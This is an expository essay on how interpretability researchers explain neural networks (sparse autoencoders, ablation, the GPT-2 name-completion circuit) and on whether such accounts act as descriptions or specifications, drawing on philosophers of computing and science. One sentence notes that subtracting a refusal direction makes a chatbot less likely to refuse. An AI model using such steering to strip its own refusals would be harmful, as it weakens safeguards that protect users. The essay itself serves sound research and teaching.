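# Explanations of neural networks as descriptions and as specifications

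## Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so engineers can build a network that translates or writes code without knowing how it does so. Interpretability researchers study trained networks and write simplified accounts of how they work. Such an account can serve as a description, which researchers revise when it does not match the network, or as a specification, which developers change the network to match.

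### How a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. For example, a unit with the weights 0.5 and −0.2 that receives the numbers 2 and 3 computes 1 − 0.6 and passes on 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the unit would pass on zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers that the units compute, called activations, change with the input.

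Most of the networks that interpretability researchers now study are language models with an architecture known as the transformer. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each one. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a laboratory specimen, each list has 768 entries. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer updates the lists, h, in two steps:

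h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

In the attention step, several attention heads each move information from one token's list to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to the lists instead of overwriting them, a researcher can ask how much a single head contributed to a particular score.

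Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. The training procedure works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

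θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where ∇L, the gradient, collects the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A training run repeats this update a great many times.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) characterise a neural network by its architecture, dataset, task (which the loss expresses) and learning rule. Developers choose all of these and can record every weight and activation, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network ends up with. Simon and colleagues say that people invented deep learning because it is so difficult to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by the pixels of an image. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

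Neural networks are difficult to explain even with full access to their weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that one could, in principle, write out an entire language model as a single enormous mathematical function. The formula would be complete but useless as an explanation of why the network behaves as it does in a given context, because an explanation that people can use has to leave things out.

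### What researchers look for inside

The obvious unit to study first is the single neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of activations. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers have not established this for large language models.

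Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or a tone. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in a vision network, which responds to images that contain a curve. A direction is a mixture of entries in fixed proportions, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the extent to which the activations match that mixture.

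Researchers who already know which property interests them can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from the activations. A probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network represents the property. Millière and Buckner illustrate this by imagining block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

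A sparse autoencoder helps when researchers do not know in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the one under study. It converts each list of activations h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original from z. In its standard form it minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

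The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of the sizes of the entries in z penalises activity in the longer list. The constant λ sets the weight of this second penalty. Each entry in z is a candidate feature. A person or, more often now, another language model labels each one after looking at the inputs on which it is most active. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

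All of this evidence is correlational, so researchers have to interfere with a component to learn what it does. In ablation, they disable part of the network and see how the output changes. A crude method is to set the part's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual level, in which case the zero itself disrupts them. Mean ablation instead replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. For example, if an attention head passes on a name from the sentence, averaging over sentences with many different names removes the information about which name it was but preserves the information that it was a name.

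Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding or removing a feature in its activations while it runs. For instance, adding a direction associated with refusal makes a chatbot more likely to refuse a request, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that, according to the researchers who isolate it, produces a given behaviour. They represent the network as a graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them, and pick out a subgraph. One small circuit consists of two attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the first head records at B's position that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head uses that record to find B and raises B's score as the next token.

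### What the accounts leave out

The results of this work range in size from a label on one feature to a diagram of a circuit or an algorithm a few lines long. A label omits how the network arrived at the feature and what later layers do with it. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often derive labels from a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, that only approximates the model. In GPT-2, they measured a substantial gap between the stand-in and the model, and it grew in the later layers. Even an accurate label may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

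The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The network gives the correct name a higher score than the other in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. That figure compares only the two names, and the correct one receives an average probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a different measure and reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent.

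Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the network on a sentence, replaced what one head sent along a particular path with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and noted how far the right name's lead fell. Heads that mattered went into the diagram, and the search moved on to whatever fed those heads. They ended with 26 of the network's 144 attention heads and an algorithm in three steps:

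1. Find all the names in the sentence so far.
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Some of the heads detect the repeated name. Others use that information to turn attention away from it, and a group that Wang and colleagues call name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the diagram by mean-ablating the attention heads outside it and measuring the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The whole network averages 3.56, and the circuit alone reaches 87 per cent of that. This is a good match, but the diagram has larger omissions than the missing 13 per cent. The study did not analyse the MLPs, although the network cannot do the task without those after the first layer. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5 per cent,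 because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. They added the backup heads to the diagram and then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the network differently. The worst set produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference they had set out to explain. The diagram therefore fits the intact network far better than it fits a network with parts removed, and predicting the result of a modification requires the second kind of fit, which is harder to achieve.

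The three-step algorithm leaves out even more, since it does not mention heads. It is also broader than the evidence supports, because as worded it applies to any sentence with names in it, whereas Wang and colleagues derived it from 15 sentence templates.

Researchers have no common standard for how much an account of a network may omit. Simon and colleagues report that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though they point to one recent proposal in causal terms. They also count the formal definition of a feature among the open problems. Researchers do share the working assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms which people can to some degree understand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka propose defining the field as the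 translation of a network's inner computations into human-understandable algorithms, but they do not specify how close the translation has to be. Barez and colleagues find that researchers use even "feature" and "concept" inconsistently. Because the vocabulary is loose, work showing that an intervention changes a behaviour can be mistaken for work that has identified the mechanism behind it, which is a much stronger claim.

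### When the network departs from its circuit

One can find a gap in the name-completion algorithm just by reading it. If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this case by inserting a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. GPT-2 small then scored the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The gap in the algorithm therefore matched a real weakness in the network, but the algorithm does not explain why the network still favoured the right name in more than three quarters of the cases.

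Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated the puzzle using their own sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit should have failed on these sentences, but it outscored the full network. When both names were repeated, the network's average logit difference was 2.118, which corresponds to roughly 89 per cent confidence in the right name over the wrong one, while the circuit on its own scored 2.722. When Mary appeared three times, the circuit scored 3.174 and the network only 1.227.

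The circuit outscored the network because of how researchers isolate a circuit. The original sentences contained no second "Mary", so the diagram had no path from that position to the heads that detect repetition. Ablating everything outside the diagram therefore stopped information about the second "Mary" from reaching those heads and left them only "John" to suppress, which happens to be correct. In the intact network they receive both names. Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding 10 edges to the original 110, and the circuit's score dropped to 1.621, below the network's. The circuit still contained all 26 heads. The choice between the two names also seems to depend partly on a head that favours whichever name came first in the sentence, which is not part of the three steps. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits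 found on one wording of the task against other wordings.

Nainani and colleagues treated the mismatch as a fault in the account and extended the circuit until it fitted better. A developer who needed the sentences completed correctly could instead treat it as a fault in the network. The right answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause, so every "John" would be an error to correct with more training. A stricter developer might require the network to follow the three steps, and reject one that uses word order to choose between two names. The logit differences are the same in each case, and they show that the account and the network disagree but don't determine which of the two has to change.

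## What makes a statement a description or a specification

People working on ordinary software also have to decide whether to correct a statement or the system it is about. Turner (2020), a philosopher of computer science, argues in *Computational Intention* that the answer depends on whether people have given authority to the statement or to the system, not on the statement itself. He calls this the direction of governance and illustrates it with a very small program.

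### One definition, two uses

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 48 and 18 it is 6. Turner writes the definition as a logical formula, which is equivalent to this:

Gcd(x, y, z) ⟺ z = max {w : w divides x and w divides y}

In words, z divides x, z divides y, and any number w that divides both is no larger than z. The definition does not involve computers, and a mathematician can prove theorems from it without writing a program.

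Turner's program is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division:

1. Divide x by y and call the remainder r.
2. If r is zero, output y and stop.
3. Otherwise, replace x with y and y with r, and go back to step 1.

Given 48 and 18, the program first divides 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so it outputs 6.

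Let P(x, y, z) mean that the program outputs z when it receives x and y. The program agrees with the definition if

∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z))

or, in words, if every output is the greatest common divisor of the inputs. This condition is weaker than it looks. A program that never finishes satisfies it, because it has no outputs that could be wrong. So does a program that tries every number from the smaller input downwards until one divides both, since the condition does not cover the method.

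Suppose a programmer sets out to compute greatest common divisors, and the program returns 3 for 48 and 18 instead of 6. The programmer keeps the definition and looks for the bug. Turner then imagines someone who finds the program on a piece of paper, in a language they do not know. They work out how to run it, try some inputs and hypothesize that it computes the greatest common divisor. If it returns 3 for 48 and 18, the hypothesis is wrong. They might replace it with the weaker hypothesis that the program finds some common divisor, but they have no reason to change the program.

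The definition, the condition and the failed test are the same in both cases, but Turner calls the definition a specification when the programmer uses it and a theory when the finder uses it. A theory in this sense is a description.

Turner shows that a definition is a specification whether programmers check a program against it by proof or by experiment, so the method of checking does not distinguish specifications from descriptions. A programmer can treat the program as a mathematical object and try to prove that it meets the definition, or can run it on a computer and check the results. Running the program also involves the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, and no proof can cover all of the physical parts.

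Turner compares this to the distinction in the philosophy of language between a sentence's content and its force. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door" have the same content, but people use them to assert, ask and order. Similarly, different people can use the definition in different ways without changing its content. The wording of an account of a neural network therefore does not determine whether it is a description or a specification. For example, the three-step algorithm for name completion in GPT-2 small would read the same in a research paper and in a list of requirements.

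Turner's usage is not universal. *The Specification of 'Specification'* (Partridge and Galton, 1995) found that computer scientists used the word in various overlapping senses, with no single agreed meaning. Turner's sense is the useful one here because it separates a statement's content from the authority people give it.

### Accounts of what happens inside

The condition on the greatest common divisor covers only inputs and outputs, whereas accounts of neural networks usually concern the steps in between. Turner's discussion of abstract and physical machines comes closer to this case. An abstract machine is a set of states and operations on paper, and a physical machine is a piece of hardware. Consider an electronic circuit in which engineers read a low voltage as 0 and a high voltage as 1, and write G for this rule of reading. The circuit's physical operation o implements the abstract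 operation p if, for any voltages a and b,

G(o(a, b)) = p(G(a), G(b))

An engineer can let the circuit combine the voltages and then read the result, or read the voltages first and combine the digits on paper, and the answer has to be the same either way.

Turner uses this equation for specifications and also requires every abstract state to have at least one physical counterpart. If the hardware fails this test, engineers reject it. For descriptions, he reverses the map, so that it assigns a physical state to each abstract state and covers every physical state. If that test fails, engineers revise the abstract machine.

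A simplified account of a network cannot meet Turner's condition for descriptions, which requires a map that assigns one physical state to each abstract state and covers every physical state. Such a map needs at least as many abstract states as physical ones. But a variable for "the name that occurs twice" has only as many values as there are names, while a vast number of different activations could correspond to each value. Researchers who describe a network and developers who specify one therefore both need a map like G, which takes many activations to one value. Because both need the same kind of map, its direction doesn't show whether the account governs the network or the network governs the account.

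### How a description becomes a rule

A description can also become a specification without any change in its wording. In Turner's example, clients early in a software project often have only a vague idea of what they need, so developers interview them, run focus groups and write down a theory of their requirements. At first, developers revise the theory whenever it misrepresents what the clients want. Once it is stable, they adopt it as the specification and judge the software by it.

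Turner calls this an intentional shift, and explains it with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein: "It is as if we had hardened the empirical proposition into a rule." For example, someone who puts two apples in a bowl, adds two more and then counts three will conclude that an apple has gone missing rather than doubt that two and two make four. People now use the statement to judge experience and no longer test it. Turner adds that people may keep shifting between the two attitudes throughout a project.

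The shift from description to specification is harder to justify for a neural network. In Turner's example, a theory about the clients becomes a specification for the software. If the theory is accurate, software that conforms to it will do what the clients want, which is a good reason to adopt it. A researcher who turns a description of a network into a rule for the same network does not have this reason, because the description records what the network did, which may have been undesirable from the start. Someone has to argue separately that the recorded behaviour is worth preserving before calling a departure from it a malfunction.

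### Lee's timing models

The computer scientist Edward Lee saw his own models change in the opposite direction over forty years. In *Modeling in engineering and science*, Lee (2019) recalls programming Intel 8080 microprocessors in 1978 for a pathology laboratory at Yale New Haven Hospital. The processors opened and closed valves to control robots that moved blood samples, and the timing was critical. Each instruction took a known number of clock cycles, between 4 and 11, so Lee could count the cycles and fill the time with instructions that did nothing. At two million cycles per second, a four-cycle instruction takes two microseconds, and 500 of them produce a delay of one millisecond. The program was a specification of the timing, and a chip that did not keep to it would have been at fault.

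Processors are now more than a thousand times faster, but the time a program takes depends on the memory, the operating system and many details of the chip. Engineers therefore use a model of the hardware to estimate the longest time a piece of code could take. Most runs finish sooner, and the variation can reverse the order of two events. This could be disastrous on an aircraft, where the crew must disarm the automatic escape slide before they open the door. By 2018, Lee's timing models had become descriptions, because when a program ran faster than expected and events happened in the wrong order, he blamed his model rather than the processor.

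Lee associates descriptions with science and specifications with engineering, much as Evelyn Fox Keller distinguishes "models of" from "models for". Physicists would blame Boyle's law if a gas did not obey it, whereas chip makers throw away silicon that does not match its logic design. Lee says, from experience rather than a survey, that most scientists and engineers use both kinds of model but usually do not know which kind they are using. The two are easy to confuse because a timed sequence of steps looks much the same whether an engineer is imposing it on a chip or estimating it from one.

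Lee does not think engineers have to accept the change. He and his colleagues have designed processors with precise, controllable timing, called PRET machines, and he reports that they need only a little more hardware and are no slower. A programmer who uses one can specify the timing again. An engineer who buys an ordinary processor can't redesign it, and can enforce a timing specification only by refusing to use the chip. Researchers who study a finished network they can't retrain are in a similar position.

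### Shopping lists and direction of fit

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the distinction between the two kinds of statement with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man wrote the shopping list himself or his wife gave it to him.

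Searle uses the story in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* to explain direction of fit. In his version, the shopper and the detective leave the supermarket with identical lists. The detective's list, like a statement or an explanation, has a word-to-world direction of fit because it is meant to match what happened. The shopper's list, like an order or a promise, has a world-to-word direction because it is meant to make something happen. Searle also separates the content of an utterance from its force, as Turner does with definitions. Turner credits the idea to the philosopher David Pears, but Turner's specification corresponds to the shopper's list and his theory to the detective's.

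Searle did not think direction of fit was enough to classify everything people do with language. Orders and promises have the same direction of fit, but an order is an attempt to get someone else to act, whereas a promise commits the speaker to act. Specifications for networks differ in the same way. A developer can adopt a requirement for its own network, or a customer or regulator can impose one. The network has to conform in both cases, but the cases differ in who is responsible for setting the requirement and who is responsible for meeting it.

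*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that direction of fit should be understood in normative terms.

On this view, which *Changing direction on direction of fit* applies to beliefs and desires, a statement is a description if it should change when it doesn't match its subject, and a specification if the subject should change instead. This holds regardless of which one changes in practice. A detective's wrong note is still a mistake even if he is too lazy to correct it. Likewise, a requirement does not become a description when a company quietly rewrites it after its network fails to meet it.

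Frost (2012) goes further and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea" because it relies on a misleading intuition of symmetry between thinking about what is the case and deciding what to do. This objection also bears on Turner and Lee, who both describe the two uses of a model as mirror images. But Frost keeps Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, and that distinction is enough to sort accounts of networks into descriptions and specifications.

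Of the two lists, only the detective's is evidence of what the man bought. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe introduced the lists while investigating the knowledge that people have of their own intentional actions without observing them. She later asks what such knowledge amounts to when a man directs a project that he cannot see and his orders are not carried out. Developers face a practical version of this problem. They may know exactly what they have required of a network, but they have to examine it to find out whether it meets those requirements.

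### A working test

Three questions are enough to classify most accounts of networks.

| Question | Description | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| What should change if the account and the network disagree? | The account | The network, or the decision to use it |
| Who decided this? | The researchers who present the account as a finding | Whoever set the requirement, such as a developer, a customer or a regulator |
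| What counts as an error? | A false statement about the network | A departure by the network from the requirement |

By this test, Nainani and colleagues used the circuit for name completion as a description, because they added ten edges to it when it did not match the network. A developer who instead retrained the network until it no longer relied on those ten edges would be using the original circuit as a specification.

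A single account may be part specification and part description. A developer might require a network to ignore word order when it chooses between two names, but have no view on how it should detect the repeated name. The part of the account about word order would then be a specification, and the rest would still be a description.

It can be hard to establish who decided whether a statement is a description or a specification, because people rarely announce the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* suggests looking at what they do. It draws on Pears's view that anyone who acts intentionally must know what activity they are engaged in and when they have succeeded. Someone who treats a definition as a specification will therefore use it to justify the claim that a device works. An observer can check for this without guessing at anyone's state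 of mind. One edit to an account is weak evidence of how a team is using it, since the edit may be a lapse, but a team that retrains its network every time the network and the account disagree is clearly using the account as a specification.

### When both sides change

Engineers often revise specifications, for example because a client changes her mind or the device turns out to be too expensive or physically impossible to build. The Stanford entry accepts that this makes Turner's picture a deliberate simplification, but maintains that a specification still sets the standard of correctness while it is in force.

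These revisions do not turn the specification into a description of the device. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013) gives the example of a phone app that filters out annoying calls. Its specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers associated with call centres and block any call from them. Suppose a hospital arranges its appointments through a call centre. The app blocks the hospital's calls, and the customer complains. The app meets its specification, but the developers should change the specification because it misrepresents what the customer wanted.

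The same document therefore describes the customer's wishes and specifies the app. The entry cites William Duncan's similar point that a program has to satisfy its own specification but also serves as a specification for the machine that runs it. An account of a neural network could likewise describe this year's network and be a specification for next year's, so it is clearer to say what an account describes and what it specifies than to call it just a description or a specification.

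The two roles are harder to separate in Searle's example of a baseball umpire calling a runner out. The call is a claim about what happened on the field and may be false, but it also settles whether the runner is out for the purposes of the game. Searle concludes that such calls have both directions of fit, whereas *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) argues that nothing can have both. In practice, one can set the dispute aside by specifying that the call should match the play and the scoreboard should match the call. An auditor's finding that a network meets a requirement could work the same way. It might entitle a company to release the network even if it was false.

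The most difficult case is one in which people adjust an account and a network to each other without a rule for which one should change. Suppose a team finds ten disagreements between the two, then removes six by retraining the network and four by editing the account. This is a reasonable way to build a system, and the account now fits the retrained network everywhere. But this agreement does not show that the team understood the original network, which the original account got wrong in ten places, or that the retrained network meets the original requirements, which the team relaxed in four places. To distinguish these claims, the team needs a record of what it changed each time and why.

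### When nobody has decided

Most neural networks have no specification for their inner workings. The task and the loss set only a rough standard for the outputs. Some philosophers of technology hold that a device's function depends only on its actual physical capacities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main objection to this view is that it leaves no independent measure of correctness. Whatever the device did would be its function, so it could never fail. Similarly, anyone who wants to say that GPT-2 small is wrong to use word order when it chooses between two names needs a standard from outside the network, which closer study of its activations will not provide.

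When researchers publish an account of a network without saying how others should use it, it is sensible to treat the account as a description by default. The researchers are asserting something about the network, and assertions have a word-to-world direction of fit, so if the network doesn't match the account, the account is wrong, at least until somebody adopts it as a requirement.

People can also disagree about which of two things has authority over the other. Turner finds an example in the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions that Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. Some theorists hold that its rules of computation define it, so any mathematical model of the calculus has to respect those rules. Dana Scott, who invented an influential family of models, seems to have given authority to the models instead. On that view, theorists would have to modify a calculus that had no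 model. Both sides require the rules and the models to agree, so the dispute makes little difference while they do. Similarly, a researcher and a developer who share an account of a network could disagree for years about whether it is a description or a specification. They would find out only when the network departed from the account and one of them started to rewrite the account while the other retrained the network.

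## Models of and models for in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science distinguish models of a phenomenon, which scientists value for representing or explaining it, from models for doing something, which they value for helping them act. A specification is a model for something, since people use it to build or judge the thing it specifies. But many models for something are not specifications, because people can use a model to decide what to do without requiring anything to conform to it.

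### Keller and the sea urchin gene

Keller (2000), in *Models Of and Models For*, draws the distinction for molecular biology. Molecular biologists had not split into theorists and experimenters, so she wanted to discuss biological theory starting from what biologists do. Her main example is a model of gene regulation that Eric Davidson and his colleagues developed from their experiments.

Much of that work concerned endo16, a gene in sea urchin embryos. Combinations of proteins switch a gene on or off by binding to its regulatory DNA. For example, if a gene needs two proteins at once, and they occur in different but overlapping parts of the embryo, only the cells in the overlap will use the gene. Davidson's group expressed the rules for endo16 as a computational model.

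Bolouri and Davidson, in *Modeling DNA Sequence-Based cis-Regulatory Gene Networks*, expect models of these networks to represent how the regulatory interactions work and to make predictions that biologists can test directly. A biologist can use the model to choose a binding site to delete and to predict how the gene's activity in the sea urchin will change. The model guides the experiment, but it remains a description, because if the prediction fails, the biologist corrects the model to match what the gene did.

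### Ratti and the bacterial enzymes

In *‘Models of’ and ‘Models for’*, Ratti (2020) develops Keller's idea for mechanistic models, which describe how the parts of a biological system work together to produce a phenomenon. He argues that "of" and "for" are two aspects of the same model rather than two kinds of model.

One of his examples is CRISPR-Cas, an immune system in bacteria. A bacterium stores fragments of DNA from invading viruses in its own genome and copies them into short strands of RNA. If the same virus returns, these strands guide Cas proteins to the matching DNA, and the proteins cut it. Microbiologists first studied the system to find out how bacteria defend themselves. Other researchers then used the guided cutting to edit genomes, a purpose unrelated to immunity.

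Ratti examines an older case in more detail. In the 1950s, biologists found that viruses grown in one strain of bacteria grew less well in others. Werner Arber proposed that bacteria make one enzyme that cuts DNA at particular short sequences, and another that chemically marks those sequences in the bacterium's own DNA so that the first enzyme does not cut them. Nobody had isolated either enzyme when he proposed this model. The first cutting enzyme Arber isolated, in 1968, did not cut at particular sequences. In 1970, Hamilton Smith found one that did, and the marking enzyme followed in 1972.

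Daniel Nathans began using Arber's model before it was complete. He wanted to cut the DNA of SV40, a virus that causes tumours, in a controlled way. After Smith wrote to him about the new enzyme, Nathans used it to cut the viral DNA into specific fragments, which led to a physical map of the virus's genome. Smith had asked what was missing from Arber's model as an explanation, whereas Nathans asked which part of it he could use elsewhere. Ratti concludes that whether a model is a "model of" or a "model for" depends on the scientist's disposition towards it.

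Disposition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Nathans could not have used the model in this way until Smith had identified the enzyme. Ratti accepts this and adds a requirement he calls portability, the ease with which biologists can use parts of a model to solve problems in a different setting. They must have identified the part and have access to it, and it must do the same job in the new setting. The model must also be right about how the parts are organised, because biologists need to know what a part does before they can judge whether it will do the same elsewhere.

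Even a portable part may be hard to use. Arthur Kornberg identified DNA polymerase, an enzyme that cells use to copy DNA, in the 1950s. He and Joshua Lederberg considered using it to make DNA in large quantities but did not work out how. Kary Mullis did so in the 1980s with the polymerase chain reaction, which makes huge numbers of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Kornberg and Lederberg already had the right disposition and a portable enzyme but lacked a way to control the copying.

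Ratti concludes that an incomplete model can be easier to use than a complete one, because biologists can pick out a useful part more easily when there is less detail around it. This is plausible, but he has too few cases to establish it. Nathans's success also depended on accurate knowledge of the one part he used, so it shows that a model can be useful despite gaps in the parts nobody intends to use.

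Nathans's use of the model also shows why "model for" is broader than "specification". If the enzyme had failed to cut SV40, he would have tried another enzyme or given up the idea rather than called the virus defective. He used the model to devise an experiment, not as a standard that the virus had to meet. Ratti distinguishes the model from the experimental protocol that scientists develop with its help, and the protocol is much closer to a specification. If a technician adds the wrong enzyme, the technician has made a mistake and should repeat the experiment rather than rewrite the protocol.

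### Is the difference in the model or in its use?

Poznic (2017), in *Models in Science and Engineering*, distinguishes two relations between a model and its target, design and scientific representation, by their direction of fit. His case study is the organ-on-a-chip, a small device that reproduces key aspects of a human organ so that researchers can study, for instance, how the organ would respond to a drug.

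The chip stands in both relations. Engineers build it from a design plan and correct it if it differs from the plan. Researchers use it to represent an organ, and it also has to be corrected if it differs from the organ in a way that matters. These demands can conflict. Suppose a chip matches its plan exactly but responds to a drug differently from a human lung. The chip was made correctly but is a poor model of a lung, so its makers would have to revise the plan and build a new one.

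Yaghmaie (2021) argues that direction of fit does not distinguish scientific models from engineering models, and that the two are alike in most respects. Engineers, like scientists, use models to predict and explain. A designer can use the plan of a bridge to work out whether the bridge will carry heavy traffic, or compare two plans to see how a change would affect the result. Both kinds of model also represent their targets by matching their structure, although someone has to decide which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the target.

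Yaghmaie illustrates the match with a plan for a television. The plan contains three types of part (a screen, a remote control and a power key) and three functions:

- f takes a screen to its remote control.
- g takes a remote control to its power key.
- h takes a screen to the key that turns it off remotely.

The plan requires that h = g ∘ f, which means that the key that turns off a screen has to be the power key on that screen's remote control. A television fits the plan if its parts satisfy the same equation. If the mute key turns off the screen, the equation fails.

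The example supports Yaghmaie's claim that the two kinds of model can represent in the same way. A reviewer who wrote the equation down after trying out the television would use the same structure as the designer. But as with Turner's greatest common divisor, the direction of fit, not the shared structure, determines whether a mismatch is a fault in the equation or in the television.

One of Yaghmaie's two counterexamples to Poznic is Concorde B, a planned second version of the supersonic airliner Concorde. The original was very noisy, so its manufacturers revised the design to include a modified engine with a slower jet of exhaust. Britain and France refused to pay for the project, so Concorde B was never built. Yaghmaie argues that the engineers therefore adjusted the model and not its target, even though they were doing engineering.

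The counterexample from science is the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard model of particle physics predicted. Earlier accelerators had only narrowed the range of its possible mass. Physicists kept the model and built a more powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. In 2012 they announced that they had detected a particle that seemed to be the Higgs boson. Yaghmaie argues that in this case scientists adjusted the target to suit the model.

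Neither case refutes Poznic if direction of fit concerns what should change in response to a mismatch, rather than what people actually change. The engineers revised Concorde's design because it did not meet the demand for a quieter aircraft, not because it misdescribed the existing one. If a factory had then built a Concorde B with the old engine, the aircraft would have been wrong and the new plan right. The physicists created the conditions for testing the standard model, but they did not make the results fit it. If the collisions had produced no Higgs boson where the model predicted one, they would have had to revise the model.

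The counterexamples do show that we cannot use direction of fit to classify whole activities as science or engineering. Engineers who redesign an aircraft first study the existing one, and at that stage they can be wrong about it. Physicists who build an accelerator need plans that the machine has to match.

Yaghmaie proposes separating the two kinds of model by how people value them. Scientists value a model for its own sake, because it represents reality, whereas engineers value it as a means of solving a practical problem. The same model can therefore be either kind, depending on the context. A computer model of a nanomaterial is a scientific model when researchers want to understand the material, and an engineering model when they use it to make something.

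Nathans's case is a problem for this criterion. He valued Arber's model as a means, but he wanted to learn about a virus, which is a scientific aim. Yaghmaie could reply that cutting DNA to a manageable length was a practical problem, but then much of laboratory science would count as engineering.

How people value a model also does not determine whether the model or its target must be corrected when the two disagree. An airport might want a model of aircraft noise only for planning its runways, but the model would still be a description. If the aircraft turned out louder than predicted, the airport would have to correct the model. A collector might treasure the plans of Concorde B for their own sake, even though the plans specify an aircraft.

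Ratti, Poznic and Yaghmaie disagree about what distinguishes a model of something from a model for something, but none of them thinks the model's content alone does. Turner reached the same conclusion about definitions. A model's content still affects whether it serves its purpose well.

### Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations

Biologists use animals such as fruit flies and mice both to represent other organisms and as tools for intervention. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) examine these two roles together in *Model Organisms*. A person can usually keep the roles apart in such cases. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that some representations describe and direct at once, and that users of the simplest ones cannot separate describing from directing.

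A hen calls her chicks when she finds food. The call directs them to come and eat, and it also describes the situation, because it works properly only if there is food. Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to action, without their forming a belief about the food, consulting a desire to eat and inferring that they should go.

Millikan's definitions rely on what she calls a proper function. A thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why things of that type continue to be produced. A thing may usually fail to perform its proper function. The eyeblink reflex exists because it sometimes keeps objects out of the eye, although most blinks are unnecessary. She calls a representation directive if its proper function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents, and descriptive if what it represents has to be the case for its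 guidance to work as it should.

Millikan denies that a pushmi-pullyu representation is just a description joined to an instruction. An animal that represents facts and goals separately has to combine them before it can act. This requires some capacity for inference, which chicks do not need to answer a call. She therefore expects pushmi-pullyu representations to have evolved before separate beliefs and desires.

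The descriptive and directive contents of the hen's call differ, so errors are easy to locate. The call is at fault if there is no food, and the chick's response is at fault if it ignores an accurate call. Millikan suggests that in human intentions the two contents coincide. Someone who intends to travel on Friday uses the same representation to guide the journey and to plan the rest of her week around it. If she stays at home, she has failed to carry out her intention, and her expectation about Friday was false.

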